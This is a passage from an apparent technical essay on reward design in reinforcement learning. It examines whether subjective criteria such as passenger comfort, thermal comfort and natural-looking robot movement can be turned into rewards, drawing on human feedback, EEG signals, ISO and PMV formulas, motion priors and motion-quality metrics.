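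A large spread in ratings doesn't always matter, though. Suppose A had rated the rides 8 and 7, and B had rated them 2 and 1. The variance would be 9 for each ride, but both passengers would prefer the brisk one, so a car that ignored who was riding would lose nothing. The loss comes from disagreement about which ride is better. Even people who all like gentle driving can disagree about this. If the gentle ride takes five minutes longer, a passenger who would accept only one extra minute will choose the brisk ride, while one who would accept ten will choose the gentle ride.

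One person's responses also vary from day to day. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a person's knowledge and exhaustion in its formal description of the situation in which they give feedback. It also notes that a true reward function might not exist when preferences are subjective and possibly inconsistent, as with aesthetic criteria. But some apparent inconsistency probably comes from missing information. For example, if a passenger rates the same ride 7 when rested and 4 when tired, the ratings may look inconsistent unless tiredness is recorded too.

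The designer can therefore avoid the problem by including information about the passenger in the record, which the argument's premises allow. A switch marked "brisk" and "gentle" would be enough for A and B, whereas more sensors pointed at the road would not help. A function that rewards whichever style the switch indicates is right for both of them, and it is still an environmental reward because nobody judges the ride.

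### What the designer sees and what the agent sees

The designer can have information about the passenger that the car lacks. Bowling and colleagues call a goal objective in this setting, where an outside observer such as the designer supplies the reward, and subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. Comfort is subjective in the ordinary sense, but it is an objective goal in this terminology if passengers send their ratings to the designer.

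The designer may observe everything the agent observes and more. Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem to the designer's observations, so if preferences over the designer's histories satisfy the five axioms, a scalar reward computed from those observations can represent those preferences. A reward that uses passengers' ratings can therefore be right for both A and B, even though no function of the car's log can.

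That doesn't guarantee good rides, because the agent must also be able to act on the difference. Suppose the designer passes each passenger's rating to the car as its reward, but the car cannot tell who is aboard. Half its brisk rides earn 8 and half earn 2, for an average of 5, while its gentle rides average 5.5. The car learns to drive everyone gently, as it would have with the averaged reward, even though every reward was correct.

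A car that recognises returning passengers and remembers their ratings can do better. Suppose it gives each person ten rides and drives gently on the first. A rates that ride 5 and B rates it 6, so the car switches to brisk driving for A and stays gentle with B. A's ratings then add up to 77 and B's to 60, an average of 6.85 per ride. Starting with a brisk ride gives a slightly lower average of 6.8, but it may be the safer test. A rates a brisk ride 8 and B rates it 2, which is easier to tell apart than 5 and 6 when people's ratings vary by a point or so.

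### Making the person part of the environment

The main objection to this argument is that it defines the environment too narrowly. Silver and colleagues, for instance, count people as part of the agent's environment. If the passenger is part of the environment, their reactions are part of its history, and a reward can depend on them.

This is correct, and it means the first premise is no longer limited to the car's log. But the designer now has a signal from the person, such as a key press, and still has to ask how well it matches the criterion.

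Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the most direct version, the TAMER framework, which removes the environmental reward from the agent's learning. A trainer approves or disapproves with two keys. The agent learns to predict the trainer's response to action a in state s, written Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The agent ignores moments without a key press, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. It also doesn't add up future rewards as an ordinary agent would, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has considered an action's long-term effects.

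In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to react to and judge each action. The software therefore spreads each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. The conventional learning methods that Knox and Stone list for comparison had cleared five or fewer by then. Some of those methods did much better after thousands of games, with a genetic algorithm reaching 586,103 lines after 3,000. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which on average accumulated more environmental reward over 20 attempts than either of two conventional learners.

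So people without programming skills can supply a reward that works, and agents learn from it quickly. But lines cleared and time to the hilltop are objective criteria. Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the highest score and used that score to evaluate the agents, because they considered measuring performance against the trainer's own standard "impractical to impossible". In their published instructions, they asked participants from the AI field to train the Tetris player "to your preference", but also offered vodka or a dinner to whoever trained the highest-scoring one. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would learn a style only because its trainer liked it.

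TAMER also has the two-passenger problem once the trainer leaves. Ĥ is a function of state and action, so if A trained the car, it will drive B briskly and B will rate the ride a 2. If both trained it and the state didn't include who was aboard, Ĥ's predictions would move towards the averages of their feedback and everyone would get the gentle ride. If trainers come to expect more as the agent improves, as Knox and Stone suspect but did not test, Ĥ also depends on when the trainer gave the feedback.

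Key presses take effort, so other researchers have looked for signals that people give without trying. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets trainers' facial expressions as reward within TAMER. It also describes an experiment in which researchers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents performed worse. So the amount of feedback a person gives isn't a simple measure of how good the behaviour is.

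### Reward from brain signals

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Part of the reward came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice an error, their EEG shows a response called an error-related potential. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a two-second stretch of EEG contains this response. The agent's reward combined 1 − p with environmental reward for completing the task and avoiding collisions.

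In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs with the EEG reward, none with a sparse reward, and 54% with a handwritten shaped reward. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 39 percentage points for the EEG reward and 45 for the shaped reward. Kim and colleagues tried three weights for the EEG signal, and the highest gave the fastest learning and the best final returns.

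For most participants, the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time. Errors of this kind needn't mislead the agent, but they mean it needs more experience to learn. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and always answers yes or no, the reward averages 0.2 after a real error response and 0.8 otherwise, so good behaviour still earns more on average. Kim and colleagues likewise observed that even participants with weaker classifiers produced useful rewards.

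A more serious limitation is that nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, Kim and colleagues replayed EEG recordings from an existing dataset, in which 12 people had watched a real robot do things they didn't expect. If the replayed signals carried any information about the agent's own movements, the software must have used some rule to decide which movements counted as errors. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn from signals as noisy as real EEG, not what people would have thought of this arm.

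The evaluation has a similar gap. Kim and colleagues say that people prefer a robot to keep some distance from obstacles, even on a longer route, and they attribute the agent's less direct paths to its alignment with such preferences. But they scored the agents on success, collisions and closeness to a predefined expert path, not on ratings of comfort.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a related experiment in which an arm with seven degrees of freedom must reach a target among obstacles. Again, the researchers trained the classifiers on EEG in advance. With the best weighting, the brain signals consistently made learning faster than a sparse reward did for all participants. Success rates were only sometimes higher than with the sparse reward, depending on the weight. Both experiments are therefore better evidence that error responses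 can help when rewards are sparse than that they capture a subjective criterion.

### Comfort or surprise

An error response indicates that someone noticed something going wrong, which isn't the same as feeling uncomfortable. The people in the dataset produced these responses when a robot violated their expectations. A passenger who knows that a taxi always brakes hard may be uncomfortable at every junction without being surprised. Another may expect a jolt and be pleasantly surprised by a gentle stop. If the response follows surprise, a car could increase its reward by braking hard in a predictable way. Averaging over more rides reduces random classifier errors, but it would not correct this problem, because the signal would measure surprise instead of discomfort on every ride.

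An experiment could test whether the error response reflects comfort or surprise by giving passengers rough and smooth rides, announcing half of each kind beforehand, and asking for comfort ratings afterwards. If the response still depends on roughness when the ride is announced, it carries some information about comfort. If it mostly disappears, it measures surprise.

Surprise may be more useful for judging naturalness, since an unnatural movement almost by definition violates an observer's expectations. But an observer who has watched a robot limp for an hour will probably expect the limp, and the error response may fade even though the gait looks no more natural than before.

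## How well physical formulas predict comfort

Vehicle and building engineers have worked on formulas for comfort for decades, so comfort is a fair test of whether a computer can calculate a subjective criterion from recorded quantities. For rides, peak acceleration predicts discomfort fairly well, while the standard vibration measure does much worse and the evidence on jerk is mixed. For indoor heat, the most widely used formula is inaccurate even for the average occupant. Formulas predict an individual's comfort poorly unless they are fitted to that person's ratings.

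### The standard measure of vibration

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several ways motion can make passengers uncomfortable. Slow movement over a long time causes motion sickness. Sustained fast vibration causes discomfort and can harm the back. Brief pushes, such as those from a lane change or hard braking, cause acute discomfort.

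The best-known formula is for vibration. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in the standard numbered ISO 2631-1, ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock*. People are more sensitive to some frequencies than others, so the engineer first filters the recorded acceleration to weaken the frequencies that matter less. If a(t) is the filtered acceleration, the measure is its root mean square over a period T:

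A = √[(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ a(t)² dt]

*Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* also gives the rule for combining directions, which is to multiply each direction's value by a factor, square the results, add them and take the square root.

The ISO standard describes ranges of values by how comfortable the ride is. According to *Design and Analysis of a Hybrid Annular Radial Magnetorheological Damper*, a paper on car suspension, a ride below 0.32 m/s² is "not uncomfortable" and one between 0.32 and 0.5 m/s² is "a little uncomfortable". The paper's new damper lowers the value for an ordinary car from 0.42 to 0.18 m/s², which makes the ride "not uncomfortable". ISO sets no limits on exposure and warns that vibration can affect people very differently.

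The standard covers frequencies from 0.5 to 80 Hz (cycles per second) for comfort and from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for motion sickness. Steady braking has a frequency of zero, so it falls outside both ranges. The filter for horizontal motion blocks slow changes. A second-order filter with a cut-off of 0.4 Hz would reduce a constant deceleration to less than 2% of its value within two seconds. The car that brakes evenly for 6.67 seconds would therefore register when it starts and stops braking, and hardly at all in between.

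Averaging also hides hard braking. Suppose the car that brakes late, at 5.6 m/s² for 2.67 seconds, does so once in an otherwise smooth half-hour ride. Even without the filter, the root mean square is √(5.6² × 2.67/1,800), or about 0.22 m/s², so the whole ride counts as "not uncomfortable". ISO says that the basic method underestimates vibration with high peaks, and gives additional methods, particularly for peaks more than nine times the root mean square. In this ride the peak is about 26 times as large. A designer who rewards a car for a low value of the basic measure is therefore relying on it to detect peaks that it was not meant to detect.

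A designer who used another standard would get different numbers. *Methods of Passenger Ride Comfort Evaluation*, a paper on metro cars, lists British and European alternatives and notes that standards may differ in their rating scales or in how they weight frequencies.

### Limits on jerk

Jerk is meant to capture the sudden onset that the vibration measure averages out. If the stopping car's brakes take 0.5 seconds to build up, the jerk is 2.25/0.5 = 4.5 m/s³ for the even stop and 5.625/0.5 = 11.25 m/s³ for the late stop.

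Whether a jerk of 4.5 m/s³ is acceptable depends on which limit the designer adopts. An ISO standard for adaptive cruise control, cited by de Winkel and colleagues, limits braking jerk to between 2.5 and 5 m/s³, depending on the car's speed, but gives no experimental basis for those values. They also cite Hoberock, who concluded in a 1976 survey of public transport that jerk above 2.94 m/s³ was unlikely to be acceptable. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) uses 1 m/s³ as the limit for comfortable jerk and 2 m/s³ for acceptable jerk. The late stop exceeds all of these limits, and the even stop exceeds most of them.

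Whether a stop meets a jerk limit also depends on how the logged acceleration is smoothed, so a limit means little unless it specifies the smoothing. De Winkel and colleagues describe a study of everyday driving in which 99% of jerks were below 2.6 m/s³ after the researchers had averaged the acceleration over one second. The same averaging would halve the stopping car's jerk figures, to 2.25 and 5.6 m/s³. The even stop would then meet Hoberock's limit, which it breaks without averaging, although the passenger would have felt the same motion.

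### What passengers felt

De Winkel and colleagues measured how uncomfortable people found different levels of acceleration and jerk. They seated 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform and gave each of them 136 brief pushes in four directions, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and jerks of up to 15 m/s³. The participants kept their eyes closed and rated the discomfort of each push with a number, relative to a sample push set at 100. Afterwards, they wrote down which numbers meant "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and four other grades, so that the researchers could convert all the ratings to one seven-point scale.

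Stronger acceleration felt worse to 22 of the 23 people. The median effect was 2.36 points per m/s², or about 3.8 points between the weakest and strongest pushes. Jerk mattered much less. Higher jerk felt worse to 6 people and better to 12, and had no clear effect on the other 5. The median effect was an improvement of 0.05 points per m/s³. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain who disliked jerk, so a car couldn't use them to predict whether a passenger would.

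In the experiment, pushes with higher jerk but the same peak acceleration were also shorter, so the results don't show that sudden braking is pleasant. For example, a smooth push that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds with a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds with a jerk of 15 m/s³. Some participants said the sharpest pushes ended too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. A car can start braking sharply and continue for several seconds, which the experiment did not test. De Winkel and colleagues accept that higher jerk may still add to discomfort.

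They also checked how well several formulas predicted each person's ratings, after rescaling each formula to fit that person. They measured this by R², the share of the variation in ratings that a formula accounts for.

| Formula | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Peak acceleration, peak jerk, direction and shape of the push | 0.75 |
| Model of how strongly people perceive motion | 0.64 |
| ISO model of shocks to the spine | 0.61 |
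| ISO vibration measure | 0.24 |

The vibration measure did worst because its filter weakens the link with peak acceleration, which mattered most to these passengers. It also predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, where passengers reported less discomfort. The best formula had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same ratings they tested it on. They note that it doesn't carry over to pushes of other shapes.

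The absolute ratings are harder to apply to real cars. On average, a forward push felt "so-so" up to 1.23 m/s² and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s². The thresholds for backward pushes, which resemble braking, were 0.10 m/s² lower. Both of the stopping car's manoeuvres would therefore be "terrible", including the even stop at 2.25 m/s². But the strongest push tested was only 2 m/s², and the participants couldn't see what was coming, which several said was uncomfortable in itself. A passenger who sees a red light ahead can brace for the stop and might rate it better.

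### Formulas in driving agents

*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) trains a car to approach traffic lights with a comfort reward that adds an acceleration term and a jerk term, each between −1 and 0. It justifies the jerk term by citing de Winkel and colleagues for a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality, but they found a small effect that mostly went in the opposite direction.

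A car that must stop in a fixed distance and time can reduce jerk only by braking harder at the peak. Suppose it takes the same 50 m and 6.67 seconds as the even stop, but applies and releases the brakes gradually. If the build-up and release take 0.5 seconds each, the deceleration peaks at 2.4 m/s² with a jerk of 4.9 m/s³. If they take 2 seconds each, the jerk falls to 1.6 m/s³ but the peak deceleration rises to 3.2 m/s². A large penalty on jerk favours the slower build-up.

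With the median effects from de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, passengers would rate the slower build-up about 2 points worse on the seven-point scale. For a passenger to prefer it, each m/s³ of jerk would have to lower their rating by nearly 0.6 points, more than ten times the median effect. These stops are harder and longer than anything in the experiment, so the calculation can't predict real ratings. But it shows that people can disagree about jerk and still agree on which stop is better, and that a designer who penalises jerk heavily needs evidence about braking, which this experiment doesn't provide.

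Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, avoids choosing a weight by limiting the accelerations and jerks available to the driving policy. The limits come from driver profiles, with the normal profile's limits strictly inside the aggressive one's. The limits allow harder braking than speeding up because people tolerate braking better. Choosing a profile for each passenger would work like the "brisk" or "gentle" switch, although someone still has to set each profile's limits. Rothenhäusler calculates acceleration at the rear axle, which is close but not identical to what a passenger feels.

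The vibration measure is better suited to controlling a car's suspension, because it was designed for the kind of motion that bumps in the road cause. *A twin delayed deep deterministic-based control method* uses reinforcement learning to train a suspension controller and evaluates the ride with ISO's filters for vertical and rotational motion.

None of these formulas includes what the passenger sees outside. A car that passes close to a lorry at constant speed incurs no penalty for acceleration or jerk, but its passenger may well be uneasy. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025) asked people to rate an automated car's driving styles and related the ratings to the distances it kept as well as to its motion.

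### Predicting who feels too hot or cold

The most widely used formula for indoor heat is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mainly students. It predicts a group's average vote on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). Its six inputs are air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. From these it estimates the difference between the heat people produce and the heat they would lose if they were comfortable, and converts that difference into a vote.

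A second formula turns the vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), meaning those who would vote −2 or below, or +2 or above:

PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At a PMV of 0, the exponential equals 1 and the PPD is 5%. At +1 or −1 it is 26%, and at +2 or −2 it is 77%. Even if the formula is exactly right, no temperature can satisfy everyone in the room, because some people feel warm or cold when the mean vote is neutral. For instance, if people's sensations follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.77, 5% of them are above +1.5 or below −1.5, which rounds to a vote of at least 2 on the warm or cold side.

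The predicted mean vote (PMV) formula is often wrong in real buildings. In *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019) compared its predictions with people's votes on how warm or cold they felt, using an international database of more than 50 field studies. The formula predicted the correct one of seven categories for only 34% of the 56,771 votes that had a matching prediction. The average error was about one point, and R² for individual votes was 0.08. People voted "neutral" 23,035 times, so always predicting "neutral" would have been right 41% of the time.

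Group averages were also wrong, which is more serious because those are what the formula is for. Cheung and colleagues found this relationship between the average vote and the prediction:

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

When the formula predicts "cold" (−3), the average person feels only slightly cool (about −1.1). Where it predicted a neutral room, 25% of people called the conditions unacceptable instead of the expected 5%. But among people who reported feeling neutral, the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) was within about one percentage point of the share who found conditions unacceptable. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting sensation rather than from converting sensation into dissatisfaction, although dissatisfaction and unacceptability aren't quite the same.

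A later test on 41,977 Chinese records, *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, found 41.2% accuracy in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling. Accuracy didn't exceed 60% for any type of building, climate or system.

Some of this error comes from the inputs. Room sensors don't record what people are wearing or how active they are, so researchers often estimate both. Cheung and colleagues attribute most of the error to adaptation. People get used to a climate, change their clothes, open windows and expect different things from different buildings. The formula also doesn't include outdoor weather, which field studies have found affects how people judge indoor temperature.

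### What a heating agent would learn

An agent that controls heating could receive a reward such as

r = −(energy cost) − λ|PMV|

where λ sets how much comfort matters. At a PMV of 0, the average vote in Cheung and colleagues' data is 0.16, which is close to neutral. If energy were free, the agent would therefore choose roughly the right conditions for the average person, despite the formula's poor accuracy.

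The exaggerated predictions become a problem when energy has a real cost. At a PMV of −1, the formula predicts that 26% of people are dissatisfied, but the average vote is only −0.25. The agent would spend energy warming a room that most people find nearly neutral. Cheung and colleagues similarly criticize the formula's use in building design, where it encourages a narrow temperature range that wastes energy.

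A designer could correct the exaggeration by applying their equation to the formula's output. This would bring the predicted averages closer to the observed ones, but R² would stay at 0.08, because rescaling a prediction doesn't change its correlation with individual votes.

### People near a moving robot

People near a robot may mind how fast it moves and how close it comes, and designers can express both as limits or penalties. Dance and Choi (2020) trained a wheeled robot to navigate with seven adjustable settings. Four cap its speed and acceleration, in a straight line and while turning. The other three are part of the reward: the shortest acceptable estimated time to a collision with a moving person or robot, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop. The robot learned to drive under any combination of settings, so the researchers could change its behaviour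 without retraining it.

To find good settings for a robot serving drinks in a café, five people compared pairs of robot runs and said which suited the job better. After 100 comparisons, the robot was filmed in a real café with the chosen settings and with settings drawn at random from a range that an expert thought sensible. The same five people preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs.

This suggests that speed, acceleration and collision time are useful for describing what people want from such a robot, and that the hard part is choosing their values. But the test has limits. The judges had helped to choose the winning settings, each of the ten winning videos appeared in three pairs, and random settings are easy to beat. The judges also saw the robot on video, and a speed that seems sensible on a screen might make someone step back when the robot approaches their table.

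Dance and Choi chose the same settings for all five participants, and suggest that accounting for individual differences would be an improvement. They expect different uses to need different settings. For example, a hospital robot would move slowly to avoid alarming patients, while a warehouse robot would move quickly to the next shelf.

### One person or the average

A formula can accurately predict comfort across a population but be of little use for predicting one person's comfort. Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Development of an adaptation table* that thermal standards implicitly assume that the PMV predicts the sensations of a large population. Even if that were true, a manager who expected 5 of 100 office workers to be dissatisfied would not know which 5. In a home with one occupant, the same 5% is the predicted chance that this person is uncomfortable, and it stays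 5% however often they complain, unless the designer includes those complaints in the formula.

Of the three building types that Cheung and colleagues compared, the PMV was least accurate in homes, where it predicted 25% of votes correctly. They suggest that people at home have more ways to adapt, such as changing clothes. This low accuracy is a drawback for a heating agent that relies on the formula, but the same few people live in a home for years, so the agent could learn from their thermostat settings.

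For rides, de Winkel and colleagues achieved a median R² of 0.75 by fitting separate coefficients for each participant. When they fitted one model to everybody, it predicted that higher jerk would slightly improve comfort, which was wrong for the six people who disliked it. Comparing the 0.75 with the PMV's 0.08 exaggerates the benefit of personal coefficients. The researchers varied the laboratory pushes widely and controlled them precisely, while most real rooms are close to neutral. The PMV was also tested on votes that had not been used to fit it.

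Fitting also takes data. Each participant spent about an hour in the simulator, including instructions, and rated 136 pushes. A taxi passenger on a ten-minute ride won't give that many ratings, so a taxi has to start from the average and adjust. The owner of a private car could give that many over a few months of commuting. The car could then calculate its comfort reward from accelerations alone, using coefficients fitted to its usual rider.

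## How naturalness of movement is rewarded and judged

People judge the naturalness of a movement by watching it, and an agent can earn plenty of reward and still look odd. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to cross courses with hurdles, gaps and walls. The reward was mainly proportional to forward speed, minus a small penalty on joint torques. The humanoid body also earned a fixed amount for every step it stayed upright and lost some for leaving the centre of the track. The agents learned to jump, crouch and turn, although the reward had no terms for these skills. But the humanoid, which could move in 28 independent ways, was prone to what the researchers call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits".

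The humanoid's gaits varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting values. Some of the variation came with slower learning or a lower final reward, which suggests that those agents had got stuck and that better training would have helped. Other gaits looked different but performed about equally well. The reward did not favour any of these over the others, so longer training would not have made the odd ones look better. Heess and colleagues found some of the gaits visually pleasing, so the reward did allow natural movement.

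### Three meanings of "natural"

A designer who wants to favour natural movement has to decide what "natural" means. It can mean that a movement resembles recordings of people or animals, that it wastes little energy, or that observers judge it to be natural. A computer can calculate resemblance and efficiency from a log and a set of recordings. Only the observers' judgement is subjective, so a designer who cares how a robot looks but rewards resemblance or efficiency is using a proxy.

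A healthy person's walk is usually energy-efficient, similar to recorded human motion and in line with what observers expect, but a robot's walk may meet only some of these criteria. A robot with a weak motor in its left knee might save energy by limping, and the limp would still look wrong. The most efficient gait depends on the robot's motors and weight, while observers' expectations come from the bodies they are used to seeing. Motion can also resemble a human's without meeting the other two criteria. A recording of an actor shuffling like a zombie is real human motion, though it is neither efficient nor how people expect someone to cross a room.

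Direct evidence of an efficient gait that observers dislike is hard to find. The nearest case is *ELEGNT* (2025), which compared a lamp-shaped robot's purely functional movements with movements designed to be expressive as well. Functional movements averaged 28.8 out of 100 and expressive ones 56.2. But these averages combine human-likeness with ratings such as engagement and perceived character, and a lamp has no gait, so this is weak evidence about walking.

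### Penalties on energy and jerkiness

The simplest way to reward efficiency is to subtract a multiple of the motors' energy use from the reward. This works well for four-legged robots. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), policies for a simulated robot produced a walk at 0.375 m/s, a trot at 0.9 m/s and a bounce related to the gallop at 1.5 m/s. Each gait was the one that used the least energy at its speed, and the pattern resembles measurements on horses. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot trained without an energy term learned to cross rough ground by bounding. Adding the term changed the gait to a trot and cut the cost of transport (the energy used per unit of weight and distance) by 76%.

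That reward had no term describing a trot, but the designers still had to choose the weight of the energy penalty, which traded efficiency against the ability to cross difficult ground. If the penalty is heavy enough, an agent can earn the most reward by standing still.

Smoothness penalties reduce the reward when jerk is high or motor commands change rapidly. They suppress trembling but don't determine the gait, because a robot that slides its feet along with stiff legs can move very smoothly. A natural walk also has a small impact each time a heel lands, so a large jerk penalty can discourage natural walking.

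Designers have also tried to specify a natural walk for humanoids in the reward itself. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, reward a straight knee in the supporting leg and arms that swing in coordination with the legs. Their software switches reward terms on and off depending on whether the robot should stand, walk or run, so that the terms for one gait do not interfere with another. The simulated robot ran, and a real one stood, walked and came to a halt. Designers can therefore express at least some of naturalness as a formula, but *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) calls human-like walking without recorded motion an open challenge.

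### Learning a style from recordings

Recordings can stand in for the list of rules. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors, which reward a simulated character for moving like the people in a set of clips. Training repeats these steps:

1. The character attempts its task, and the software stores each transition, which is a pair of consecutive states 1/30 of a second apart.
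2. The software reduces both states to a list of features: the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet.
3. A neural network called the discriminator receives some transitions from the clips and some from the character. It learns to output a number D close to 1 for recorded transitions and close to −1 for generated ones.
4. Each of the character's transitions earns a style reward that depends on D.
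5. The policy learns from a total reward, half of which is for the task and half for style.

The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

| Discriminator output D | Style reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (classed as recorded) | 1 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.75 |
| −1 (classed as generated) | 0 |

A character that imitates the clips perfectly does not earn 1 per step. Let p be how common a kind of transition is in the clips and q how common it is in the character's movement. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of both, the output that minimises its squared error is

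D = (p − q)/(p + q)

With perfect imitation, p equals q for every transition, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. An arm swing that the actors often make and the character hardly ever makes earns close to 1. If the character makes it three times as often as the actors, D falls to −0.5 and the reward to 0.44. The style reward therefore pushes the character towards the mixture of movements in the clips, and the same arm swing can earn different amounts at different stages of training. (Peng and colleagues also add a penalty that keeps the discriminator's training stable, which this calculation leaves out.)

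This makes the style reward hard to classify as environmental reward. A computer calculates it without human judgment, but the rule changes as the discriminator learns. It isn't a reward model either, because nobody has rated any movements, and human taste affects it only through the choice of clips.

The method can produce complex behaviour from little instruction. Peng and colleagues gave a humanoid 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, and rewarded it for matching target speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. It walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, without being told which clip suited which speed. With a single 18-second zombie clip, the humanoid shambled at 1 m/s and achieved 94% of the maximum task return. The discriminator measures how closely movement resembles the supplied clips, and it works just as well when they show a bad walk.

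### What the recordings have to contain

The clips must show the wanted style and cover the movements the task requires. When Peng and colleagues supplied only walking clips, the humanoid never broke into a run at high target speeds, and its task return fell from 90% of the maximum to 46%. With only running clips, it could not match the slow target speeds, and its return was 63% of the maximum.

The method also assumes that the character's body can roughly do what the actors did. A robot with shorter legs or heavier arms may be physically unable to copy a human's movements, and the discriminator can then always tell the robot's movements from the human's. Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator still gave useful guidance for a wide range of movements.

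The result also depends on which features the discriminator receives. When the researchers removed the joint speeds, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. A single transition of 1/30 of a second may also be too short to reveal some faults. For instance, every moment of a limp might resemble a moment in some clip, even if no actor limped. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) gives its discriminator short sequences of states to capture more of how a movement develops.

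Even with suitable clips, the policy may imitate only a few of them and ignore the rest. In a test with a front flip, the character tended to shuffle forwards without flipping because that kept it from falling over. The fault was in the learning rather than the reward, since a real flip would have scored higher.

These problems also occur on real robots. *Hiking in the Wild* trains walking and running separately, because a humanoid trained on both sets of clips together walked fast with long strides when it should have run. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested five gaits and concluded that motion priors help with steady, repetitive gaits, but that designers should weaken or remove the priors for highly dynamic ones. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) replaces the discriminator's single score with a model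 that predicts how the whole body should move next, and rewards the robot for following the predicted joint angles and positions.

Designers must also choose how much weight to give style. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 clips of human walking and the same style formula, but gives style a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the task. These weights can change which gait the agent learns. If a new gait gains 0.5 in style and loses 0.2 in task reward at every step, the agent adopts it under weights of 0.5 each, because the total rises by 0.15, but keeps the old gait under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the total falls by 0.13. The paper also evaluates the motion prior separately from its energy-saving mechanism, which is sensible because efficiency and human likeness are different goals.

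### Recorded movement that looks wrong

Recordings of people are an imperfect standard for naturalness, because a robot that replays them can look less human than one that generates its own movements. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people watched videos of a simulated humanoid gesturing while it spoke, and rated them out of five. Replayed human gestures, which software had adapted to the robot's body, averaged 2.67 for human-likeness, while gestures generated by the paper's own method averaged 3.45. The recordings probably lost some of their human quality when the software fitted them to a different body. The participants judged only gestures, and the result might differ for walking.

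The figure that performs a movement also affects how people judge it. *Reality Check* (2026) showed people computer-generated gestures on different avatars. The motion affected ratings of human-likeness far more than the avatar did, but the avatar changed how much the ratings differed between motions. A discriminator that receives only joint angles and speeds would give the same motion the same score on every avatar. A designer could partly fix this by collecting ratings on the robot that people will see.

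### Metrics of motion quality

Researchers need to evaluate movement as well as reward it, and they usually report a few standard metrics. Some measure physical faults. According to the survey *Motion Generation* (2025), these metrics include how far a foot slides when it should be planted on the ground, and peak jerk, which measures how abrupt a movement is at its most abrupt moment.

The most common metric of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network converts each motion into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of those features between generated and recorded motions. Lower is better. For a single feature, it reduces to

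FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

The FID scores a whole collection of motions, so it can overlook faults in individual ones. Suppose the only feature is step length, and the recorded steps average 70 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. One generated collection is identical except that every step is 3 cm longer, which few people would notice. Its FID is 9. In another collection, 99 motions in 100 match the recordings and the other shows a frozen figure with a step length of 0. The average falls to 69.3 cm and the standard deviation rises to 12.1 cm, giving an FID of about 5, which is a better score than the first collection's because a lower FID is better.

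Real FIDs use many features, but the problem remains. *Think Before You Move* (2025) warns that the metric largely misses mild foot sliding, or a figure hovering a few centimetres above the floor. *HIPC* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, reports peak jerk alongside FID. Peak jerk would detect a sudden twitch, but not a figure that hovers smoothly.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) tested how well such metrics match people's judgments. In 18,260 questions, annotators watched four computer-generated motions, each 2.5 seconds long, and picked the one that looked most natural, pleasing and free of faults. The researchers split each choice into three pairs, the winner with each of the other motions, and checked how often a metric scored the winner higher; guessing would get half the pairs right.

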